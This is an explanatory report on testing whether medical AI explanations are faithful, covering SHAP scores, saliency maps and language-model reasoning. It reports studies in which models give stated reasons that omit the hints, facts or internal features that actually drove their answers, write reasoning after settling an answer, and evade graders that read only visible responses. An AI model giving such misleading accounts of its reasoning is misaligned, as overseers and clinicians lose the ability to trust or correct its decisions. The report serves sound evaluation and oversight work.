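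In the "either result is enough" column, the score of 0.14 is correct. Adding lactate first raises the risk from 0.06 to 0.31, an increase of 0.25. Adding it after bicarbonate raises the risk from 0.31 to 0.34, an increase of 0.03. The average increase is 0.14. Bicarbonate gets the same score, so the starting risk plus the two scores equals the final risk (0.06 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.34).

In the "mostly bicarbonate" column, lactate adds only 0.03 whichever result is added first. SHAP software could still report about 0.14 if it fills in a missing bicarbonate from patients with a similar lactate, because those patients will tend to have a low bicarbonate too. The score then reflects the correlation between the two results in patients and is misleading about how the model used lactate.

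If neither result matters much, the reported 0.14 is probably wrong, and the hospital should replace other inputs, such as breathing rate, to find the real cause. Before calling the explanation unfaithful, it should replace all the related blood results together, because a third one, such as blood acidity, could be keeping the predicted risk high. It should also repeat the test with lactate values from SHAP's reference patients, since a single "normal" value may differ from theirs.

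These calculations keep the other 29 inputs at the patient's own values, so they only approximate the full Shapley value. The hospital should also check that the combinations of values are realistic. For instance, low bicarbonate with normal lactate can occur in kidney failure, so the training data probably includes it.

Doctors can easily misread a SHAP score as a forecast of what would happen if an input changed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a medical example in which the pattern of SHAP scores can't be related to how the prediction changes with the input.

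The same patient shows why reasonable definitions of faithfulness can conflict. If either result alone keeps the risk at 0.31, an explanation that names only lactate does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing lactate doesn't lower the risk. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that published criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A report that calls an explanation "faithful" therefore needs to name the test it used.

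### Randomising the model's weights

The randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. The tester replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the explanation. If the heat map from a pneumonia model looks the same after this change, it probably reflects the shapes in the X-ray rather than what the model learned about pneumonia.

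*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to eight heat-map methods for chest X-rays. A method passed if its maps from the original and randomised models differed at least as much as its maps of two different X-rays. Five methods failed on images of collapsed lungs, and two failed on images of pneumonia. XRAI marked the abnormal areas better than any other method on both sets of images but failed the randomisation test on both.

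More recent results are better for at least one method, Grad-CAM. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, randomised the last layer of a conventional image network and found that the Grad-CAM maps changed almost completely, with an average correlation of 0.03 with the original maps. Grad-CAM had also passed in the earlier study. But passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and a map that highlighted exactly the wrong regions could also pass.

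The opposite test is to change the model's output and see whether the heat map changes too. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, made subtle changes to chest X-rays that reduced a commercial prototype's area under the curve by 8.6% without affecting its heat maps. Human experts found it difficult to tell which images had been changed. A hospital could use this test on a supplier's product because it doesn't require access to the model's weights, whereas randomising the weights would normally require the supplier's help.

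### Repeating explanations and comparing methods

The simplest stability test is to explain the same output several times without changing anything. If lactate ranks first in one run and ninth in the next, the log shouldn't present either ranking as the reason for the output. The earlier experiments with LIME showed that random sampling alone can cause such differences. Stability is necessary but is only weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model, because software that always named lactate would also pass the test.

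A harder test compares explanations from two models trained separately on the same data. Arun and colleagues scored the similarity of the two models' heat maps from 0 to 1. For collapsed lungs, the best heat map method scored 0.64 and the worst 0.18, whereas two networks trained specifically to outline the abnormality scored 0.98. Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the maps were unfaithful.

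Comparing methods on one model avoids that problem. For the conventional network in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed about how much each map concentrated on the chest, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 across the three sites. LIME agreed poorly with both, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.45. Disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which method is wrong, and the methods may be measuring different things. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because several methods can share a flaw.

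### Planting a known shortcut

Without a record of a model's reasons, researchers can test explanations on a model built so that they already know its reasons. They add an irrelevant mark to the training images so that it predicts the label, confirm that the model relies on the mark, and check whether the explanation identifies it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays used to estimate a child's age. They put a hospital tag on every training image from children who hadn't reached puberty. To confirm that the model used the tag, they added it to images the model had placed in other age groups and measured how often the answer changed to "before puberty". They classed a model as relying on a mark if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than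 10% of the time for every mark they tested. They also ran tests with other marks, such as a blurred background, and with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

The heat maps could reveal a visible tag when the tester already suspected it and used images that contained it. They worked less well for the blurred background. They also falsely highlighted marks that a normal model didn't rely on. In a separate experiment with 200 people who judged a dog-breed model, none of the explanations helped participants find a shortcut they hadn't been told about.

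This is partly because a heat map can highlight only what is in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment on photographs in which a model learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and then misclassified a sheep that had no patch. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep but did not show that the missing patch had caused the error. An X-ray model that had learned to associate a chest drain with a collapsed lung could similarly miss the condition in a patient without a drain.

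False alarms may be an even bigger problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, so it helped predict the answer. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none of the training images. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images for models from all three conditions. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

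Highlighting a watermark wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the models that had never seen a watermark became slightly less accurate when one appeared, so it did affect some of their outputs. But the maps didn't show whether a model was slightly disturbed by the watermark or had learned to use it as a shortcut. A radiologist who saw colour over a hospital tag would be equally unable to tell which of these had happened.

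Other results are more encouraging. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) planted three kinds of misleading signal in chest X-rays and found that SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be readable, detected them best. Both sets of findings can be true, because a method may reveal a shortcut in a controlled test and still fail in practice when nobody knows what to look for. A more direct approach is to edit the image and see whether the model's answer changes, which *RoentMod* (2025) develops for chest X-rays. This doesn't require a heat map. A hospital could, for instance, remove the tag from 100 X-rays and compare the model's answers before and after.

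### Agreement with radiologists

Many studies that appear to test heat maps for faithfulness compare them with a radiologist's markings instead. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

In the best-known comparison, a 2022 study described in Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods on ten findings in chest X-rays. The best method overlapped with the reference markings 24% less, on average, than a separate group of radiologists did. For lung lesions, which are often small, it did 76% worse. These figures can't show whether the maps misrepresented the model or the model itself relied on the wrong part of the image.

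As a baseline, Arun and colleagues averaged all the markings of collapsed lungs in their training and validation images and used that one fixed map for every patient. It scored 0.14, where 1 is perfect, and XRAI was the only heat-map method to score significantly higher, at 0.22. On pneumonia, the fixed map scored 0.47 and XRAI 0.52. A map can therefore look fairly plausible because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the chest.

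Radiologists still locate findings more accurately than heat maps do. In the November 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues, the brightest point of the best Grad-CAM maps fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by radiologists. The study also tested whether a plausible map suggests that the model is right, by scoring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and comparing this score with the model's own confidence. At two hospitals in Vietnam, 56.6% of one model's positive findings were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with maps most concentrated on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%. On X-rays from the hospital that had supplied the training data, selecting by map was slightly worse than keeping all the findings.

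This result doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful. If a model mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for pneumonia, a faithful map will highlight the lung. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, for one of the two networks, the values in the full map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, add up to the model's score apart from a constant. The full map therefore accurately shows which regions of the final layer contributed to the score, but only coarsely, on a 10 by 10 grid.

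Improving plausibility can make some faithfulness scores worse. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) examined a brain tumour model whose training made its maps match the tumours better. Its insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but its deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third measure stayed at 0.57. A supplier that advertises better overlap with tumours has therefore not shown that its explanations are more faithful.

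Heat maps from models that combine images with text seem especially unreliable. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid each of 256 squares of a chest X-ray in turn to see which ones changed the model's answer. They compared the results with attention maps, which show the parts of the image that the model gave most weight. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the correlation was −0.10, so the squares that affected the answer were slightly less likely to be highlighted. On a second dataset it was 0.06, also close to zero.

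LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when given only the text. Its map couldn't explain much because the image hardly affected the answer. An ordinary X-ray classifier did better in the insertion test, but it scored 0.690, only slightly above the 0.666 for a random order. Hiding squares has the same weakness as other deletion tests, but Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation for MedGemma when they filled the gaps in different ways.

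A better benchmark would use only cases where the model is known to have used the region an expert marked. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) edits each expert-marked region and keeps only the cases where the edit shows that the region drives the model's answer. If a heat map misses the region in one of these cases, it has missed something the model used. But this method excludes cases where the model relied on something unexpected, which are often the ones a hospital most needs to find.

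### Models that people can read directly

Most of these tests are unnecessary for a readable model because its calculation is the explanation. For a logistic regression, the hospital can multiply each input's weight by the difference between the patient's value and a reference value. The result is that input's exact contribution to the total, which the formula then converts into a probability.

The contributions still depend on the reference values. If lactate and bicarbonate are closely correlated, the model may also put most of the weight on either one with little effect on its accuracy. The explanation is faithful to the model in both cases, but it doesn't show which test result reflects the cause of the illness. A formula with hundreds of inputs may also be exact but unreadable in practice.

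Readable models can make a bad shortcut easier to spot. Hackstadt gives the example of a sepsis model sold by the health-record company Epic. The model relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. In a points score, "diagnostic test ordered: 4 points" would be visible before anyone used the model on a patient.

A readable model may be less accurate, by an amount that depends on the data. Evidence from Rudin and others suggests that the loss is often small for tables of meaningful measurements. A hospital can check this for its own patients by training a readable model on the same records, setting both models to produce 6,000 alerts a quarter, and comparing how many deteriorating patients each one finds in a later period. If the readable model finds 30 fewer patients a quarter, the hospital has to decide whether exact explanations justify that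 loss. If the difference could be due to chance, the hospital has little reason to keep the complex model and test its explanations.

The choice is harder for the X-ray reader. Attri-Net shows that researchers can build more interpretable image classifiers, but the hospital would need to test such a model on its own X-rays, including those from different machines and departments. Unless the new model performs about as well as the complex reader, the hospital will probably keep the complex reader, store its heat maps as unverified evidence, and use edited images to test whether it relies on the shortcuts that radiologists suspect.

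## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model's stated reasoning has a weaker built-in link to its output than a feature attribution does. SHAP scores at least have to add up to the predicted risk, but nothing forces a model's written explanation to match the computation that produced its advice.

A language model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones partly because of how developers train it. The model first learns to continue text, including a lot of well-argued medical text. Further training then rewards correct answers and responses that people or other models prefer. A model that can answer a textbook case from its opening line, and then writes a careful argument for the answer, gets the same reward as one that needed the argument to reach the answer.

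The answer may also be settled before the model writes any reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a software tool. In some cases the probe could predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the internal activity towards the opposite choice changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and task. When the choice changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one.

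The invented hospital's language model could work in a similar way, although these were not medical decisions. The words "crushing chest pain" in a referral letter might be enough for the model to produce "emergency", and it might add the paragraph about risk factors only afterwards. That paragraph could be medically correct without explaining why the model gave its advice.

### Changing one fact in the case

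The most direct test is to change one fact and run the model again. Suppose a referral letter describes a 72-year-old with a sudden headache who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. If the advice drops from "emergency" to "routine" when the hospital deletes warfarin from the letter, the drug affected the advice and the stated reasons should mention it.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this test into a score. They had a second language model list the facts, or concepts, in each question and write new versions with one concept changed or removed. They then compared the tested model's answers and explanations across the versions. For a concept C in question x:

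CE(x, C) = average of D_KL[P(answer | x with C changed) ‖ P(answer | x)]

EE(x, C) = share of explanations that give C as a reason

F(x) = correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in x

CE is the concept's causal effect on the answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of answers changes, and is zero if it doesn't change. EE is the effect the explanations imply. F is close to 1 if the explanations cite the influential concepts most often, and negative if they most often cite the least influential ones.

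For the headache referral, the hospital could measure a fact's effect more simply, by checking how much less often the model advises "emergency" when the fact is missing. For example, it could run the referral 50 times with the fact and 50 times without it.

| Fact removed from the letter | Fall in the share of "emergency" advice | Share of explanations citing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden onset | 0.60 | 1.00 |
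| Warfarin | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Vomiting | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Age 72 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The correlation is only 0.26 because the explanations rarely mention the warfarin and nearly always mention the vomiting. If they mentioned the warfarin 90% of the time, the correlation would rise to 0.63.

On 30 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, Matton and colleagues found faithfulness scores of 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty ranges were too wide to rank the models, with GPT-4o's running from 0.05 to 0.65. All three models are now old.

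One question concerned a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and denied being underweight. Her mental state on arrival had a larger effect on Claude's answer than any other concept (0.32), but none of the explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less.

Newer models have done little better on similar tests. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then blanked out those passages one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and treat this as a sign that the models produced their reasoning after reaching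 an answer. That comparison is weak because each model originally got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly when passages were missing.

The 10% figure is more reliable, but it doesn't mean that 90% of the reasons were false. Another clue may have been enough to keep the answer the same, as with the second patient's lactate and bicarbonate.

Random variation can distort this test in the other direction. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). Models also scored worse on questions they answered more consistently. The researchers suspect that correct answers often come from shortcuts. However, an unstable answer may change on any rerun, and that change would then be mistaken for an effect of removing the concept. A hospital should therefore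 rerun the unchanged case several times to see how often the answer changes anyway.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether a model's stated reasoning reflects changes to the question. They edited medical exam questions by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a symptom or reversing a word such as "mild". When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", one model still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across 11 models with public weights, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

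That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping that answer was usually reasonable. An explanation also doesn't have to mention a change in age that doesn't affect the answer. Reasoning that restates a fact no longer in the question, as in the mountain sickness example, is much harder to justify.

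Some answers changed when they shouldn't have. The clinicians examined 75 changed answers and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one case, the model classified a patient with signs of sepsis as non-urgent after a change in the patient's age or sex. The invented hospital could run the same check by swapping the patient's sex in a sample of referral letters where sex has no medical bearing. If the advice changes, any explanation that leaves out the patient's sex is incomplete.

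### Inserting a misleading hint

Another test, which Turpin and colleagues helped establish in 2023, adds something to the prompt that shouldn't decide the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions its influence. In one of their tests, which Matton and colleagues reused, models had to choose between two people in an ambiguous situation, with a weak clue about each. The models could make choices that reflected social bias and use the clues to justify them.

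In a 2025 study, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites those results and reports a wider test of 12 models with public weights on general knowledge and science questions. These models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, so the low figures from 2025 don't describe every newer model.

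The medical results depend heavily on which text the researchers read. Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The three models then chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in about half of them, while those from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. A program counted the acknowledgements by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones.

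In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of misleading text, a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong answer and a simple assertion that the wrong answer was right.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer: made-up claim | Chose the wrong answer: bare assertion | Response mentioned the claim | Response mentioned the assertion |
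|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often and appeared in their responses less often. Some responses mentioned the made-up claim to reject it, so a mention doesn't always mean the claim influenced the model.

Two of these models also show their reasoning trace, the long working text they produce before the response. Their traces mentioned the misleading text in 81% to 98% of cases. GPT-5.4's full trace isn't available, and Linzmayer and Elhadad note that the makers of other leading commercial models also withhold full traces. A hospital that uses such a model can usually log only the response, which is less revealing than the trace.

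In practice, the misleading text could be a diagnosis staff have copied from note to note until it looks like a confirmed fact. The invented hospital could test for this by adding "GP considers this routine" to a letter that describes the signs of a stroke. A GP's opinion is legitimate evidence, so the model isn't necessarily wrong to give it some weight. But if the advice drops to "routine" and the stated reasons mention only the patient's mild symptoms, the log won't show what changed the advice.

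### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues popularised a different approach, interfering with the reasoning itself. A tester cuts the reasoning short, deletes a step or inserts a mistake, then makes the model continue to an answer. Suppose the model writes that a breathless patient has an oxygen level of 88%. The tester changes this to 98% in the reasoning but leaves the letter unchanged. If the model still advises an emergency referral, its advice didn't depend on that sentence.

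Xu and colleagues made changes of this kind for 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The typical change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer, and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did.

The input still included the question, however, so the model could have ignored the damaged reasoning and worked out the answer again. In the example above, the letter still gives the oxygen level as 88%. Average accuracy can also stay level while some answers become correct and others become incorrect.

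A change in the answer can mislead too. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read images and text, points out that earlier tests didn't control for deference. A model may follow corrupted reasoning because it is in the prompt, even if the model's own reasoning normally has little influence on its answers.

Linzmayer and Elhadad avoided the first of these problems by testing the model's reasoning with the misleading text removed from the question. They took 40 traces in which the smallest model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning that text. They cut each trace at various points, attached the part before the cut to the question without the misleading text, and had the model finish. Any pull towards the wrong answer then had to come from the reasoning. In the typical trace, the wrong answer became at least 50% likely about a third of the way through for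 made-up claims and nearly three-quarters of the way through for bare assertions.

The reasoning in these traces therefore affected the model's answers, because it carried the error to a new question. It was still a poor explanation, since a reader would have seen an argument for the wrong answer and no sign of what had prompted it.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers have access to a model's internal activity, they can compare it with the text. Ahsan and Wallace did this in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), using two small Google models and real hospital notes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a particular theme. One feature responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and imprisonment.

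Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened this feature while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a feature linked to white patients had little effect. Race did not appear as a factor in any of the models' reasoning. In one example, the reasoning attributed the risk to the patient's stress and anxiety.

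The experiment shows that a model's stated reasons can omit a strong internal influence. It doesn't show how often race affects the models in ordinary use, because the researchers raised the feature artificially. Since the feature also responded to gunshot wounds and arrests, part of the increase may have come from its association with violence.

Probes need similar caution. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes the usual method, which averages a model's internal activity just before it starts reasoning, separately for cases that end in "yes" and cases that end in "no". The difference between the averages is a direction, and the probe measures how closely the activity in a new case aligns with it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe used during the reasoning may detect the candidate answer the model is about to write rather than a settled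 decision. For example, a model about to write "pneumonia" might reject that diagnosis in the next sentence.

A hospital can't run these tests on a commercial model it reaches over the internet. It could ask the supplier for results, or use a model with public weights for the decisions where testing matters most.

### What stated reasoning can still reveal

Most of these tests used exam questions that the models could often answer without reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that asking nine models to reason step by step typically didn't improve accuracy over asking for the answer directly. The reasoning had little influence on answers that didn't need it, which isn't surprising.

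*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared what probes could read inside two models with what the written reasoning had revealed so far. On relatively easy general knowledge questions, probes could read the final answer almost from the start. On difficult science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the written steps helped the models reach their answers. In medicine, a model might recognise a typical heart attack at once but need written steps to adjust a drug dose for weight, kidney function and two other medicines. Its written steps are more likely to be its real reasons for the dose than for the diagnosis.

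Failing to mention a hint also doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. If the GP's comment tips a borderline referral to "routine", the patient's mild symptoms may still have counted, in which case an explanation citing only the symptoms would be incomplete rather than invented. But the omitted comment could be what matters most to a family who wants to know why their relative had to wait.

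The strongest positive evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave models short profiles, including patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or returning breast cancer. Other models then tried to predict the first model's answer for a slightly different profile, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

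NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If observers predict 80% of answers correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30.

Scores for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model itself, not just general medical knowledge.

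Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, killing four men instead of four women, and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

This test measures whether an explanation helps a reviewer predict the model's next answer, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons led to the first answer. An explanation that says "older men with chest pain are at high risk" could help predict the next answer even if the model wrote it after settling on the first. The profiles were also much simpler than a hospital record.

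Even reasoning that didn't cause the answer can be worth reading, because it may contain a relevant fact or a mistake that the doctor can spot. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate when given step-by-step reasoning, though nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful.

### Cited guidelines, passages and test results

A citation is easier to check than an argument. If the language model cites a headache guideline, a reviewer can confirm that the guideline exists, that it is current and that the passage supports an emergency referral. The model may still have based its advice on the words "sudden headache" and then found a suitable passage.

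The hospital could test this by rerunning the case without the passage. If the advice stays the same, the passage may not have mattered, or the model may have learned the same guideline in training. A more informative test is to change the passage, for instance by replacing "same-day referral" with "referral within two weeks". If the advice follows the altered text, the passage influences it. If it doesn't, the model may be ignoring the passage or giving more weight to what it learned in training, and either way the logged citation isn't the full reason.

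*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of check on real records from Texas Children's Hospital. The system it tests, Cedar, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict outcomes such as high blood pressure and lists the test results and other record values behind each prediction. Only 4 of 70,246 cited values failed to match the record.

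Cedar's matching rule was loose for some tests because it accepted any value within 0.5 of the recorded one, or within 5% if that was more. A cited HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 6.9% would match a recorded 7.4%, even though the study's treatment target was below 7%. Information from a source can also change when it is written into a prompt. According to one guideline note the developers gave Cedar, about half of young patients lose control of their blood sugar on metformin alone within three years, but the trial behind the note had followed patients for an average of 3.9 years.

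The researchers then tested whether the cited values influenced the predictions, using 110 of them.

| What the researchers hid from the model | Average change in predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Everything except the cited values | 0.05 |
| The ten most important cited values | 0.32 |
| Ten values chosen at random | 0.065 |

These results are fairly good evidence that the citations as a group were relevant. The first result is weaker than it looks, because Cedar cited about 28 values per prediction, which probably left much of the useful record in place. Hiding one cited value at a time rarely changed the prediction much. A long list of citations can therefore be faithful as a whole even if a doctor can't tell from it which value mattered.

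A model's stated reasons can also hide a simple rule. Palacios and colleagues reviewed Cedar's errors in type 2 diabetes and found that Cedar mostly predicted that a patient's last recorded state would continue. "This patient's blood pressure was high at the last visit" might have explained many predictions better than two dozen citations.

### Asking a second model to grade the reasons

Doctors don't have time to read every rationale, so a hospital might use a second language model to grade them. The grader can check whether the reasoning is clear, medically sound and consistent with the letter. But if it is given only the text, it has no more access than a human reader to what produced the advice.

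Developers usually validate model graders by comparing them with clinicians. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such graders in healthcare, describes studies in which asking the grader to reason step by step affected how well it agreed with clinicians. This agreement shows that the grader is good at judging whether explanations are plausible, but it could be perfect even if none of the explanations were faithful.

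The Cedar study shows that a plausible rationale may reveal little about whether a prediction is right. Two specialists in childhood diabetes read the cited evidence and reasoning for 63 cases, without seeing the predicted probability or what had happened to the patient. Cedar was wrong in 31 of these cases. In 29 of those 31, at least one specialist reached the same wrong conclusion from the rationale, and in 24 both did. A model grading the same text would probably have approved many of these misleading rationales too.

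*C2-Faith* (2026) gives graders a harder task by adding faults to sound reasoning, such as a missing step or a step that doesn't follow from the previous one. This tests whether graders notice bad logic instead of rewarding fluent text. However, even perfectly logical steps can be a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

Graders can still help with the experiments in a narrower way, by checking whether an explanation mentions the warfarin or acknowledges a hint, which depends only on the text. Their accuracy varies even on this task. A model's labels agreed closely with a person's in the study by Linzmayer and Elhadad, but the grader in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* matched human labels 80% of the time.

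A grader can also look for signs that something other than the clinical evidence swayed an answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested a small OpenAI model in this role. Given a description of what to look for and the reasoning traces of gpt-oss-120b, it caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. When it read only the visible responses, it never caught more than 32%. The researchers wrote the description using the same data, so it might work less well on new cases. If a grader reads only the response and flags nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the answer was based on the clinical evidence alone.

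### What to write in the log

The hypothetical hospital should log the language model's reasons as a statement the model produced, not as an established cause. It can write "The model's stated reasons were sudden onset and vomiting", which is accurate whatever the tests find. Writing that the model advised an emergency referral because of those symptoms would assert a cause that nobody knows until the hospital has tested that case.

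The log should keep the reasoning trace separate from the visible response, since the trace is more likely to mention a misleading note. If the supplier provides only a summary of the trace, the log should label it as a summary. As with the other systems, the log should also record the full inputs, including any passages the model retrieved but didn't cite. Without them, a reviewer can't tell that the stated reasons left out the GP's comment.

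When decisions follow written rules, a hospital can avoid much of the problem by deriving the decision from the logged reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements. A solver, which is a program that applies formal logic, then works out the decision and the smallest change that would reverse it. For example, a patient might be ineligible only because the trial requires stage IV cancer and theirs is stage III.

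The paper also proposes testing any system that names such a condition by changing the condition and counting how often the decision reverses. VERDICT's reversal rate is 100% by design, as long as the logical statements are right. The language model can still misread a record, but a reviewer can find the mistake in the statements and run the solver again.

The invented hospital could use this design for referrals with clear criteria, such as an oxygen level below a fixed limit. It would be less useful for a patient with vague symptoms and a worried GP, because nobody has written a rule that settles such a case.

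## Estimating how many decisions have a faithful explanation, and acting on the result

To estimate faithful coverage, a hospital draws a random sample of complete rationales from each AI system, tests whether each one is faithful, and applies the pass rate to all of that system's complete rationales. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the test detects unfaithful rationales without rejecting faithful ones.

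### Tests of one decision and tests of a method

The estimate needs a test that can classify each sampled rationale as faithful or unfaithful. Suitable tests include rerunning an alert with its top-ranked inputs replaced, hiding the highlighted part of an X-ray, and deleting a stated reason from a referral letter.

Other tests, such as randomising a model's weights or retraining it without the top-ranked inputs, assess only an explanation method or a model as a whole. Mayne and colleagues also use an average score, so 0.37 doesn't mean that 37% of explanations are faithful. These tests can help a hospital choose an explanation method, but they can't show what proportion of its explanations are faithful.

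In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well existing tests judge single explanations. Two experts labelled over 1,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning from four language models as faithful or unfaithful, and the researchers tested eleven detection methods against those labels. The best method overall was to have a second language model judge the whole chain of reasoning. On biology questions, the closest subject to medicine, this method's F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, with 100 as perfect) was 79.2 for reasoning from a small Llama model but only 42.5 for reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

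The experts couldn't see the models' internal reasoning either. They looked for outward signs such as skipped steps or one-sided evidence, so a judge could agree with them and share their mistakes.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed the same benchmark and found that a language-model judge did much better when the answer was right (an area under the curve of 0.83) than when it was wrong (0.68). A standard test that deletes reasoning steps tended to give higher faithfulness scores to reasoning that the experts had called unfaithful than to reasoning they had called faithful. The researchers suggest this happens because a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so the test scores that step as unimportant. A hospital shouldn't pass or fail a language model's rationales on step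 deletion alone.

The invented hospital uses these rules:

- **Deterioration alert:** replace the three top-ranked inputs, and any closely related results, with values from similar patients. The rationale passes if the risk falls further than it does for 95 of 100 random sets of the same number of inputs.
- **Chest X-ray:** hide the highlighted region. The rationale passes if the output changes more than it does for 95 of 100 random regions of the same size.
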